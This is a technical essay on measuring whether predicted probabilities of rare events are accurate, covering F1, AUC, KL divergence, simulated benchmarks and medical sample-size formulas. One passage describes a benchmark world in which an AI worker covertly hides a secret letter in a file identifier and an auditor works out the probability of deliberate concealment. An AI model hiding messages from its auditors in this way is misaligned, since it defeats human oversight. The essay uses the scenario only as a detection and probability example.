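# Measuring whether predicted probabilities of rare events are accurate

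## Why accuracy and F1 say little about predicted probabilities

Rare-event prediction means estimating how likely an uncommon event is in a particular case, such as a card payment being fraudulent, a machine failing on its next run, or a patient attempting suicide after a clinic visit. The estimate often comes from a classifier, a program that learns from past cases and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each new one. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event happens, and the cutoff for calling an event rare is a matter of convention. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) classifies events as extremely rare at a base rate of up to 1%, very rare from 1% to 5%, and moderately rare from 5% to 10%.

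Some users of a classifier need only a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to block a payment, but others need the probability itself. An insurer multiplies it by the size of the loss to set a premium, and a hospital adds up the probabilities for all its patients to decide how many staff to hire. If the predicted probability is 0.45 when it should be 0.09, the premium is five times too high, however well the classifier separates risky cases from safe ones. Accuracy and F1, two of the most common measures of classifier performance, do not detect this kind of error. When events are rare, a model with very inaccurate probabilities can even score higher on these measures than a model with accurate ones.

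### Probabilities and outcomes

The true probability of a case, p, is the chance of the event given everything in the model's input about that case. The predicted probability, q, is the model's output. The outcome, y, is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Because p depends on what the input contains, two patients with identical records have the same p, even if one of them later attempts suicide and the other does not.

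Nobody observes p directly, and we can learn very little about it from a single outcome. If a case has p = 0.091, then about ten times in eleven the event doesn't happen and we record y = 0, as we almost always would if p were 0.001. Otherwise we record y = 1, which is also what we would usually record if p were 0.9. The prediction 0.091 is correct whichever outcome occurs. To learn much about p, we have to count events over many similar cases. For example, 1,000 cases with p = 0.091 produce about 91 events, give or take nine or so.

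### From a probability to a yes or a no

The usual way to score a classifier starts by throwing most of the number away. Someone picks a decision threshold, often 0.5 by default, and the classifier flags every case whose q is at or above it. Comparing flags with outcomes gives four counts:

- true positives (TP), flagged cases in which the event happened
- false positives (FP), flagged cases in which it did not, or false alarms
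- false negatives (FN), events that the classifier missed
- true negatives (TN), unflagged cases in which nothing happened

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the flag matches the outcome, (TP + TN) / all cases. Precision is the share of flagged cases in which the event happened, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of events that the classifier flagged, TP / (TP + FN). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

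F1 does not include true negatives. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) considers this an important flaw for clinical use, but it is also a reason to use F1 when events are rare, because it leaves out the many easy negatives that inflate accuracy. More importantly here, a prediction affects both measures only through which side of the threshold it falls on. At a threshold of 0.5, changing a prediction from 0.51 to 0.99, or from 0.49 to 0.0001, changes neither measure.

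### Four models on the same 10,000 cases

Suppose there are 10,000 new cases, of which 9,000 are low-risk (p = 0.001) and 1,000 are higher-risk (p = 0.091). The expected number of events is 9 in the first group and 91 in the second, for a total of 100 and a base rate of 1%. Four models make predictions for these cases.

| Model | q for the 9,000 low-risk cases | q for the 1,000 high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|
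| Accurate | 0.001 | 0.091 |
| Constant | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Memorising | 0 | 1 for 100 arbitrary cases, 0 for the other 900 |

The accurate model gives the correct probability for every case. The constant model gives every case the same probability, which matches the average but is wrong for each case. The zero model gives every case a probability of 0. The memorising model reproduces every outcome in its training data, but on new data it captures only a loose link between events and the high-risk group. It assigns a probability of 1 to 100 high-risk cases, selected more or less at random, when the true probability for each is 0.091.

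At a threshold of 0.5 the four models score as follows. The counts are averages over many repetitions, hence the fractions of an event.

| Model | Cases flagged | Events caught | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 0 | 99% | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 99% | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 99% | 0 |
| Memorising | 100 | 9.1 | 98.2% | 0.091 |

Accuracy cannot distinguish between the accurate, constant and zero models, because none of them flags anything. A classifier that always answers "no" has an accuracy of one minus the base rate, as *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out. At a base rate of 1%, that is 99%.

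F1 is worse than accuracy for choosing among the four models, because it favours the one with the worst probabilities and ranks the perfect one level with a model that always outputs zero. The memorising model flags 100 cases and catches 9.1 of the 100 events, so its precision and recall are both 0.091, and so is its F1. The other three models have an F1 of zero.

Every case in the example has less than a 50% chance of ending in an event, so a model with the right probabilities never reaches 0.5. To get an F1 above zero at that threshold, a model has to overstate some of its probabilities. This situation is common with rare events, because even the riskiest cases the input can identify usually end without an event.

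### Tuning the threshold

A threshold of 0.5 is a poor choice for rare disasters. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that accuracy treats a false alarm and a missed event as equally bad, and few people would judge a rare disaster that way. They also show how to choose a better threshold. If the probabilities match the frequencies of events, and the harm of a false alarm is c and the harm of a miss is 1 − c, then the best threshold is c. A threshold of 0.05 suits someone for whom a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

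At a threshold of 0.05, the accurate model flags all 1,000 high-risk cases. It catches 91 events, raises 909 false alarms and misses 9 events, so its F1 is 182 / 1,100, or about 0.165. The memorising model's F1 stays at 0.091 because it outputs only zeros and ones, so changing the threshold between them has no effect. The constant and zero models can only flag everything or nothing, and flagging everything gives an F1 of about 0.02. The accurate model therefore has the highest F1 when the threshold is tuned.

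Accuracy, by contrast, falls from 99% to 90.8% when the accurate model starts flagging cases, so anyone who tuned for accuracy would go back to never flagging. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, argues that this is the general pattern, and that the best threshold under F1 also moves towards 0 or 1 as events get rarer. His alternative is recall divided by a weighted sum of the false-alarm rate and a constant, with the weight set by how much an institution wants to avoid false alarms. It is meant to keep the best threshold away from 0 and 1.

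Multiplying every prediction of the accurate model by five would not change its best F1. The low-risk cases would get 0.005 and the high-risk cases 0.455, so the predictions would add up to 500 events when only 100 will happen. But with the threshold moved to 0.25, the inflated model would flag the same 1,000 cases as before, so its best F1 would still be 0.165. A model that gave 0.40 to the low-risk cases and 0.41 to the high-risk ones would predict 4,010 events in total and also reach 0.165, at a threshold of 0.405. Nikolopoulos's measure would not change either, because it too depends only on the rates of correct and false flags.

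Does this matter? For a single yes-or-no decision, with enough recorded outcomes to tune each model's threshold separately, perhaps not. Flores and colleagues cite earlier work showing that picking the best threshold for a badly scaled model has the same effect as correcting its probabilities first. The trouble starts when somebody takes the number at face value. Say a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm. The right threshold on true probabilities is then 0.25, and the two models lead to very different bills:

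- With the accurate model nobody acts on any case, and the 100 missed events cost 300 units.
- With the inflated model people act on all 1,000 high-risk cases, and the 909 false alarms and 9 misses cost 936 units.

The second bill is three times the first, from a model with an identical best F1.

Models similar to the inflated one exist in practice. *WildfireSpreadBench* (Gopakumar and Pannozzo, 2026) tested six models that predict which patches of land will be burning the next day. Predicting no fire anywhere is about 99.9% accurate on this task. Two of the models were trained with extra weight on burning patches (50 times for one and 964 times for the other), which pushes their outputs upwards. The model with the weight of 50 had the best average precision, a summary of precision over all thresholds, but came fifth of six on F1. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged four to five times the area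 that burned.

Neither result shows whose probabilities are better, or that one measure is good and the other bad. Gopakumar and Pannozzo caution that part of the gap comes from output scaling and the choice of threshold, and they ran each configuration only once.

F1 can also change when the predictions stay the same. *Does Your Wildfire Prediction Model Actually Work, or Just Score Well?* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) scored the same outputs from eleven wildfire models under different rules for what counts as a hit. When the rule required the right map cell at the right time, most of the models scored close to zero. Looser rules, which also accept near misses in space or time, changed the ranking, and AlphaEarth ranked first under one of these rules and sixth under another.

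### AUC and the number of events

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids the choice of a single threshold by using all of them. It plots recall against the false-alarm rate, the share of non-events that the classifier flags, as the threshold moves from 1 down to 0. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen event has a higher q than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

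In the worked example, the accurate model has an AUC of 0.909, the memorising model 0.541, and the constant and zero models 0.5 each. This ordering is more sensible than the one F1 gave at a threshold of 0.5. But AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so the inflated model also has an AUC of 0.909, as does the model that outputs 0.40 and 0.41. The constant model, which gets the base rate right, ties with the zero model, which treats the event as impossible. *Evaluation of Prediction Performance Metrics in the Rare Event Setting* (Minus, 2023) distinguishes discrimination, which AUC measures and which is how well a model separates events from non-events, from calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities agree with observed proportions.

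*Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) tested whether AUC is a reliable measure of ranking when events are rare. It used simulations based on real health records, with 149 predictors and a suicide attempt in 0.92% of cases, and varied the size of the data sets to separate the effect of a low event rate from the effect of having few events. AUC's reliability depended on the number of events, not the event rate. When there were few events, AUC estimates were biased and unstable and their confidence intervals were unreliable, but with 1,000 events the bias was close to zero even at a low event rate. Accuracy and precision depended on the event rate even in large samples, so their values are not directly comparable between populations with different base rates.

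Nikolopoulos is more critical of AUC, arguing that it approaches 1 and stops distinguishing between models as events become very rare. This argument seems weak, because AUC compares event cases with non-event cases and doesn't depend on the proportion between the two groups, so rarity alone should not raise it. The simulation evidence is more convincing, and it supports checking the number of events before trusting an AUC. A single sample of the worked example, with about 100 events, would be somewhat small.

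### An old problem

The weakness of accuracy has been known since 1884. In July of that year John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts for districts in the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts the debate that followed. Finley had forecast a tornado 100 times and been right 28 times, and had missed another 23 tornadoes, so 96.6% of all his forecasts were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied that saying "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Gilbert then tried dividing the hits by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses, a measure that *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) notes is closely related to F1. Finley's forecasts do beat a constant "no" on such measures, with an F1 of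 0.37 against 0. But they carried no numerical probabilities, so yes-or-no measures were enough to evaluate them. According to Murphy, the first weather forecasts to quantify their uncertainty appeared only in 1906. Even so, Nichols, who took part in the debate, observed in 1890 that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might be too low to justify an ordinary forecast, which is essentially the modern argument about thresholds.

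Classifiers now routinely output probabilities, but researchers still mostly evaluate their yes-or-no predictions. Flores and colleagues used a language model to list the measures applied to classifiers with two possible outcomes in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers used accuracy. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log loss. Both are proper scoring rules, which means their expected value is best when a model reports the true probability. A language model's count is bound to be rough, but the gap is far too wide for counting errors to change the conclusion.

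The habit is most striking in work that sets out to predict a probability. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) aim to predict criticality, the probability that an autonomous system will fail within a given time from its current state. They write it as the conditional probability of failure given the state, which is p in the sense used here. They test their model on a simulated lunar lander and a simulated two-legged walker, with more than 10,000 non-events for every event. Yet their stated aim is high precision and high recall, and they report only ROC curves, precision-recall curves, AUC, and the shares of failures and non-failures that the model identifies correctly. They never compare predicted criticality with how often failure followed.

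The published lander results don't show whether the model's predicted probabilities are accurate. The final model identifies 99.18% of failures and 99.06% of non-failures, with an AUC of 0.985. At 10,000 non-events per event, the remaining 0.94% of non-failures produce 94 false alarms for each failure, a precision of about 1%, which is poor for an alarm. These figures are consistent with the model outputting about 0.01 for the states it flags, which might be perfectly accurate, or 0.9, which would be badly wrong.

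The outputs may be too high because the last training stage, which Bai and colleagues added to sharpen the predicted criticality, uses only episodes that ended in failure. Failures are therefore far more common in that stage than in reality. Precision, recall and AUC would not reveal any resulting inflation, for the same reason that they did not reveal the factor of five above. Bai and colleagues could have checked the outputs directly by restarting the simulator from the same state thousands of times with fresh random numbers. The fraction of runs that crashed would have been close to the true probability.

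## Where known true probabilities come from

To compare q directly with p, researchers have to control the process that produces the outcomes or repeat it many times. Bai and colleagues could have done this by restarting a simulator. Other researchers choose the probabilities themselves, compute them for a small artificial world, draw a huge number of samples, or ask many people the same question.

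### Choosing the probabilities first

The simplest method is to pick p and then draw the outcome at random. The worked example uses this method. Liu, Kaku and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Probability Estimation*, did the same with real photographs. They took UTKFace, a collection of face images that lists each person's age, and invented a disease whose risk depends on age:

1. Look up the person's age, z, and calculate p from a fixed formula.
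2. Draw the outcome at random, so that the person gets the disease (y = 1) with probability p.
3. Train a model on the photographs and outcomes only, and keep the values of p for testing.

The training set has 16,641 photographs, the validation set 4,738 and the test set 2,329. The model is given no ages or probabilities, so it has to learn from labels of zero or one that the risk depends on something visible in a face.

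Liu and colleagues used five formulas, which give very different spreads of risk.

| Scenario | Formula for p | Age 10 | Age 30 | Age 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | z / 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^(−25(z/100 − 0.29))) | 0.01 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Skewed | z / 250 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Centred | z / 300 + 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Discrete | 0.1, plus 0.2 for each of the ages 20, 40, 60 and 80 that the person has passed | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

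The skewed scenario imitates car-crash prediction and has low probabilities, but the event is not rare. The risk is above 10% for everyone over 25 and below 1% only for children under three. The scores that Liu and colleagues report imply a base rate of about 13%, above even the 10% limit for "moderately rare" in the survey by Shyalika and colleagues.

The same method can produce rarer events. Dividing age by 2,500 instead of 250 would lower the base rate to about 1.3%, with roughly 220 events in the training set and 30 in the test set. Thirty events are too few to score predictions against outcomes with much precision. Knowing the true probabilities avoids this problem, because predictions can be compared with p even if the test set contains no events.

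The risks listed in the face data differ slightly from the true probabilities given the photograph, because the formula uses the person's age and the model has only the photograph. Suppose a photograph could equally well show someone aged 30 or 50. In the skewed scenario, the listed risk is then either 0.12 or 0.20, but the true probability given the photograph, and so the best possible prediction, is their average, 0.16.

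The effect may be fairly large. As a best case, Liu and colleagues trained a model with freshly drawn outcomes on every pass through the data. In the linear scenario, its predictions still missed the listed values by about 0.11 (the square root of the average squared error), or 11 years of age. Some of that error probably comes from imperfect learning and some from people not looking their age. A smaller experiment in the same work uses pictures of ten kinds of object, each kind with its own probability from 0 to 0.9. It mostly avoids the problem because a picture usually makes clear what kind of object it shows.

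### Adding up a simulated world

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem entirely by calculating p from exactly the facts the model is given. It uses small artificial worlds, each with a list of possible states and a probability for every state. A state is a complete set of facts about a case. One fixed rule determines the outcome from the state, and another determines which facts the model is given. The outcome is uncertain because many different states match those facts.

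If x stands for the visible facts, the true probability is

p(x) = (total probability of the states that look like x and end in the event) / (total probability of all states that look like x)

One of the worlds contains companies that may default on their debts. A company defaults if its resources, plus a random adjustment hidden from the model, fall below its obligations. The adjustment is 0 with probability 0.76, +1 or −1 with probability 0.09 each, and +3 or −3 with probability 0.03 each. For example, a company might have obligations of 9 and resources of 7 before counting its cash buffer, with the buffer also hidden from the model.

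| Cash buffer | Probability of this buffer | Adjustments that lead to default | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0, −1 or −3 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −3 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.25 | none | 0 |

The true probability is 0.48 × 0.88 + 0.27 × 0.03 + 0.25 × 0, or about 0.43. The calculation is exact because none of its inputs are estimates. The full credit-risk world has 393,660 such states, which a computer can easily enumerate.

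Language models read text, so Dai and colleagues turn each case into a short memo. This could change the true probability. If the writer of the memo knew that the company later defaulted, for example, gloomier wording might give the outcome away. If the memo left out a visible fact, the reader would have less information than the calculation assumes. Two conditions rule this out:

- The memo depends only on the visible facts, so it reveals nothing extra about the outcome.
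- Each visible fact has its own fixed phrase, so a program can recover all of the facts from the memo.

Reading the memo then gives the same information as knowing the visible facts, so p stays the same. Fixed templates meet both conditions automatically, but their prose is rather stiff. Each memo also contains eight irrelevant details, such as the number of charts in a report, which a model has to learn to ignore.

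ProbabilityBench has three worlds, and none of them is about a rare event.

| World | Question | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Will the paper be accepted? | 0.241 |
| Covert transfer | Did an AI worker hide a secret letter in a file name? | 0.5 |
| Credit risk | Will the company default within a year? | 0.211 |

The covert-transfer world could easily be changed to make the event rare. In the current version, the worker hides the secret letter at a fixed place in a 16-letter identifier half of the time, and otherwise all the letters are random. If an auditor knows the secret letter and finds it in the right place, the probability that the worker put it there on purpose is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/26), or 0.96. If the worker did this in only one report out of 1,000, the probability would be 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999/26), or about 0.025, so most matches would be accidents. Dai and colleagues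 did not include a world like this, so their results provide little direct evidence about rare events.

### Sixteen models against exact probabilities

Dai and colleagues used the three worlds to test eight general language models and eight "decision models", which return a probability directly instead of writing text. They gave each model 25 example memos with their outcomes, then had it predict 900 new cases per world. They measured error with KL divergence, which is the expected log loss of q minus that of p and is zero only when q equals p.

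GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest error in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. Both cost $2 per million input tokens. Perplexity Decider, a decision model, cost $0.02 and was the cheapest in every world. Fourteen results were on the frontier, meaning that no other model had both a lower price and a lower error. Ten of them came from decision models. Dai and colleagues do not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

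A separate study varied the number of examples from 0 to 50 for two of the models. In peer review, the error of the decision model Jev fell from 0.248 to 0.203, while the error of GPT-5.6 Luna, a general language model, rose from 0.199 to 0.411.

Predicting the base rate of 0.241 for every paper would give an error of about 0.36, based on the entropies that Dai and colleagues published. Luna did clearly better than this constant prediction with no examples, but worse with 50, when its error was 0.411. It may have relied on accidental patterns in a small number of outcomes, since 50 memos with many details each can easily contain such patterns. But this is a guess, and the effect of examples on Luna varied a lot between the three sets of test cases. In credit risk, more examples helped both models.

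Before calculating the error, Dai and colleagues raised any prediction below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowered any above 0.999 to 0.999. This affected under 3% of the predictions in the main comparison, where base rates were above 20%, but it would matter more if events were rare. If most true probabilities were around one in a million, a good model would look the same as one whose predictions were a thousand times too high.

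### Running the process billions of times

The probabilities of some events are too complicated to calculate, but the events are easy to repeat. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied one such event, a small language model picking a particular token (a word or part of a word) to follow a random input. The motivation is AI safety. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that some actions of an AI system would be so harmful that they must never happen, so even a minute probability is worth knowing.

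Wu and Hilton used three models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings or English words in random order. Each model always outputs its top-scoring token, so the only randomness is in the input. They ran 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs for each combination of model and input type, and treated the share that produced a given token as that token's true probability.

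They then selected 256 tokens per combination with shares between 10^-9 and 10^-5 (two combinations had fewer than 256 such tokens). The task was to estimate these probabilities from only about 65,000 runs. Plain sampling with that many runs would almost always produce no events, so a method has to estimate the probabilities in a cleverer way. Here each "case" is a token, and q is the output of an estimation method.

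### How precise a sampled probability is

A share of 4.3 billion runs is still an estimate, and its precision follows from a short calculation. In n independent runs, the number of events has a mean of np and a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing by n gives the estimated probability, which has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing that by p gives the relative standard error:

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np) when p is small

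Precision depends on the expected number of events, np, so more runs help only by producing more events. With 100 events the relative error is about 10%, and halving it takes four times as many runs. In the worked example, a relative error of 10% takes about 1,000 runs at the higher risk of 0.091 and about 100,000 at the lower risk of 0.001.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this rule to Wu and Hilton's probabilities. The reference values at the bottom of the range are very rough.

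| True probability | Expected events in 2^32 runs | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-7 | 429 | 4.8% |
| 10^-8 | 43 | 15% |
| 10^-9 | 4.3 | 48% |

The lowest reference probabilities are probably also too high on average, because of how Wu and Hilton selected the tokens. They included a token only if its measured share was at least 10^-9, which required at least five events. A token with a true probability of 0.7 × 10^-9 would be expected to produce only three events, but almost one time in five it would produce five or more and be included with a reference probability that is too high. Tokens that fell below five events by chance were excluded, so their low estimates couldn't offset the high ones.

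Noise in the reference probabilities could affect which method appears best. Parulekar and Liu compared their estimation method with an older one by Wu and Hilton, then repeated the comparison without the tokens that had fewer than 20 or fewer than 50 events. Under a penalty that treats over- and underestimates about equally, the newer method no longer won in every case. However, the rarest tokens have the noisiest references, so removing them shifts the comparison toward more common tokens as well as reducing the noise. Among tokens with 50 to 200 events, where the references are reasonably good, the newer method still won on all three models. Among tokens with 2,000 events or more, it lost on two of the three. The change therefore seems to come mostly from the newer method being better at very rare tokens, and less from noise.

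If no event occurs, sampling gives only an upper limit on the probability. A probability of 3/n would produce at least one event in n runs about 95% of the time, so seeing none in 4.3 billion runs suggests a probability below about 7 × 10^-10, though it could be far lower. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a failure that requires 20 unusual conditions at once, each with a probability of one in a hundred. If the conditions are independent, the failure has a probability of 10^-40, which is too low to measure by sampling.

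### Asking many people

For some questions the uncertainty lies in human judgement, and researchers can ask many people to make the same judgement. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, did this for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories such as cat, dog and truck. They paid 2,571 people online to sort the 10,000 test pictures and collected 511,400 judgements, about 51 per picture. In the resulting data set, CIFAR-10H, a picture that five out of 50 people call a cat has a probability of 0.1 for "cat". ChaosNLI, which Dai and colleagues mention as a text counterpart, has repeated judgements on whether one sentence follows from another, a task called natural-language inference.

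These shares do contain useful information. When Peterson and colleagues trained image classifiers on them instead of on a single label per picture, accuracy on other CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 83.5% to 84.5%, and the probabilities improved more than the accuracy.

Vote shares are estimates, and poor ones for small probabilities. If 1% of people would call a certain picture a cat, there is about a 60% chance that none of 51 people will. Measuring that 1% to within 10% of its value would take about 9,900 judgements of the one picture.

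More judgements would not remove careless answers either. Peterson and colleagues excluded people who got fewer than 75% of the obvious check pictures right, so someone who got one in five wrong could stay in. When the probability being measured is 1%, even a small rate of careless clicks can easily exceed it.

It is also unclear what such a share is the probability of. The picture either shows a cat or it doesn't. The share measures how often a certain group of people, given certain instructions, will choose the word "cat", and Dai and colleagues point out that collecting the labels differently can change the values. The share is fine for predicting what people will say, but it is a weaker basis for judging whether a model's probability that the picture shows a cat is accurate.

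### What the model is allowed to see

Even an exact true probability depends on the information available. The company in the credit-risk example had a 0.43 chance of default when the model was not given its cash buffer. If the buffer is 1 and the model is given that figure, the correct answer is 0.88. In ProbabilityBench's hardest setting, the memo also omits how much of the company's debt is due soon. The amount is 6 for this company, but from the memo it could also be 1 or 3, so the correct answer drops to 0.11.

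So the same company has a true probability of 0.88, 0.43 or 0.11, depending on the memo, and two models with different inputs need different reference probabilities. A model that gives the right probability for its memo has no error. Error against the true probability measures how well a model uses its information, but not whether that information is good enough for the purpose. A lender would much rather have the model that gives 0.88.

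### Whether success carries over to real data

A model or training method that does well in a simulated world may still do badly on real cases, though there is some evidence that results carry over. Liu and colleagues tested the same training methods on dashcam videos, where the task was to predict a collision and the true probabilities were unknown. Two of the methods discourage confident predictions, which should hurt accuracy when most true probabilities are close to zero. These two had by far the largest errors in the skewed face scenario and the worst Brier scores on the dashcam videos. This is encouraging because the methods' design gives a reason to expect the result in both tests. But collisions were not rare in the dashcam test either, since they accounted for 16% of its samples.

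ProbabilityBench builds its peer-review and credit-risk worlds the same way, with eight relevant factors, a hidden adjustment and memos written from templates. Yet extra examples made Luna's probabilities worse in one world and better in the other. If a finding can reverse between two worlds this similar, a low error in a simulated credit-risk world is fairly weak evidence about how a model would do on a real bank's loans.

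## Absolute, squared and relative error against the truth

When the true probabilities are available, measuring a model's error means turning thousands of gaps between q and p into one number. There are several ways to do this, and when events are rare they can rank the same models differently. Three are common:

- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of |q − p|.
- Mean squared error is the average of (q − p)². Liu and colleagues use it as the gold standard for judging other measures.
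- KL divergence is the average of p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

Absolute, squared and relative error here all compare predictions with true probabilities. MAE against outcomes is a different measure and has its own faults. The four models score as follows on the 10,000 new cases of the worked example.

| Model | MAE | Mean squared error | KL divergence |
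|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.0162 | 0.00073 | 0.0184 |
| Zero | 0.0100 | 0.00083 | infinite |
| Memorising | 0.0182 | 0.0090 | infinite |

The accurate model ranks first on all three measures. The zero model ranks second on MAE, ahead of the constant model, but ranks below the constant model on the other two measures.

### Why the zero model has the lower MAE

A model that always outputs 0 has an MAE equal to the base rate, because each error |0 − p| equals p. Raising every prediction from 0 to 0.01 makes each of the 9,000 low-risk predictions worse by 0.008 and each of the 1,000 high-risk predictions better by 0.01. This adds 72 to the total error and removes only 10, so always predicting 0.01 gives a higher MAE than always predicting 0.

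Squaring gives large errors more weight. The same change now adds 0.72 to the total across the low-risk cases and subtracts 1.72 across the high-risk ones, so the constant model has the lower total squared error.

More generally, the median of a set of values is the single number with the smallest average absolute distance from them, and the mean is the one with the smallest average squared distance. In the worked example, the median of p is 0.001 and the mean is 0.01. When events are rare, most cases usually have probabilities well below the mean, so predicting too few events tends to give a lower MAE. The constant model predicts 100 events, which is the right total, and the zero model predicts none, yet the zero model has the lower MAE.

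The memorising model's squared error also sets it apart from the rest, at 12 times the constant model's. Its 100 predictions of 1 are each off by 0.909, and they account for half of its MAE but 92% of its squared error.

### KL divergence and its two directions

KL divergence, the avoidable part of a model's expected log loss, is infinite if the model gives probability 0 to any event that could happen.

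The zero and memorising models both score infinity, so the score doesn't help compare them. Dai and colleagues raise any prediction below 0.001 to 0.001. That floor would give the zero model a KL of 0.0325, while a floor of one in a million would give it 0.101. The constant model scores better with either floor.

The constant model's KL of 0.0184 is a useful benchmark because any model with a higher KL on these cases is worse than one that ignores the input and always outputs the base rate. Dai and colleagues point out that the constant model's KL equals the mutual information between input and outcome, which is how much the input reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

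Papers differ in the direction of KL they use. Dai and colleagues put the true probability first, as above. Liu and colleagues put the predicted probability first, which gives q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). For the worked example this changes both the values and the order:

| Model | KL, true probability first | KL, predicted probability first |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0184 | 0.0189 |
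| Zero | infinite | 0.0104 |
| Memorising | infinite | 0.0335 |

The second version weights the logarithms by the model's own probabilities. When q is 0, the event's term is zero, leaving −ln(1 − p), which is about p for a rare event. The zero model therefore scores roughly the base rate and beats the constant model, as it did on MAE. Only the first version equals the avoidable log loss, so it is the safer choice for rare events.

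A low KL in the first version guarantees a low MAE, because MAE is at most the square root of KL/2. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. For example, the constant model's KL implies only that its MAE is below 0.096, which is about six times the model's actual MAE.

### Setting sample sizes in medicine

Medical statisticians call MAE against true probabilities the mean absolute prediction error, and they use it to decide how many patients a study needs. The method grew out of simulations that van Smeden, Moons and colleagues (2018) presented at the symposium *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers* and published the following year. They wanted something better than the old rule of at least ten events per predictor. The resulting formula for logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, is

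n = exp((−0.508 + 0.259 ln φ + 0.504 ln k − ln m) / 0.544)

where φ is the base rate, k is the number of predictor parameters and m is the target error. For a base rate of 6.3%, ten parameters and a target of 0.01, it gives about 4,225 patients. Halving the target takes about 3.6 times as many.

The researcher chooses m in the formula, and the choice makes a large difference. *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models* (2024) sets m at one tenth of the base rate. In its simulations, the formula came fairly close to that target. For example, with a base rate of 10% and an AUC of 0.85, meeting the target required 47 events per predictor, and the formula gave 52.

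*Development and validation of a predictive nomogram for vascular crises* (2024) sets a much looser target, with m at 0.05. Vascular crises are a complication that occurs in about 5% of reconstructive surgeries in patients with oral cancer. With 30 candidate predictors, the formula gives a required sample of 544 patients. But 0.05 is also the base rate, so predicting 0 for everyone would meet the target without any data. A target of one tenth of the base rate would require about 37,000 patients. The study had 1,251 in its training group, for which the formula implies an error of about 0.03.

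Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, tested whether the formula also works for models built from many decision trees. They compared logistic regression with three such methods:

- Bagging trains each tree on a different random resample of the patients.
- Random forests also limit each tree to random subsets of the predictors.
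- Boosting builds trees in sequence, with each one correcting the errors of the trees before it.

Their main data set covers 217,216 patients admitted to hospital with acute heart problems, of whom 6.28% died there. They fitted a model to the real data, took its predictions as the true probabilities, and drew new outcomes from them. Then they trained all four methods on a sample of the size the formula recommends and measured the error on the remaining patients. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting, and used five different models in turn to generate the true probabilities.

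The table shows the median error with 4,225 patients, the recommended number for a target of 0.010.

| Source of the true probabilities | Logistic regression | Bagging | Random forest | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0080 | 0.0443 | 0.0326 | 0.0206 |
| Bagging | 0.0678 | 0.0740 | 0.0608 | 0.0683 |
| Random forest | 0.0633 | 0.0705 | 0.0570 | 0.0634 |
| Boosting | 0.0193 | 0.0459 | 0.0324 | 0.0149 |
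| Logistic regression with interactions | 0.0246 | 0.0433 | 0.0314 | 0.0246 |

Logistic regression was the only method to meet the target, and it did so only when the true probabilities had also been generated by logistic regression. Boosting needed about 3.5 times as many patients to reach 0.010 when boosting had generated the true probabilities. Bagging and random forests never came close. Boosting did better in a second data set, on heart failure with a death rate of 11.3%, where it met two of three targets at the recommended sample sizes, again when boosting had generated the true probabilities.

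When bagging generated the true probabilities, about 6.6% of patients died, so predicting 0 for everyone would have had an MAE of about 0.066. Three of the four methods, including bagging itself, had a higher MAE.

Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues found that bagging and random forests gave most patients a probability of exactly 0. These methods use the share of trees that vote for death as the probability, and often no tree does so for a low-risk patient. The absolute error of such a prediction is only the patient's true risk p, while the KL divergence would be infinite. A hospital could not use these zeros to tell patients with a 1% risk from patients with a 0.01% risk.

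### When a small error is large

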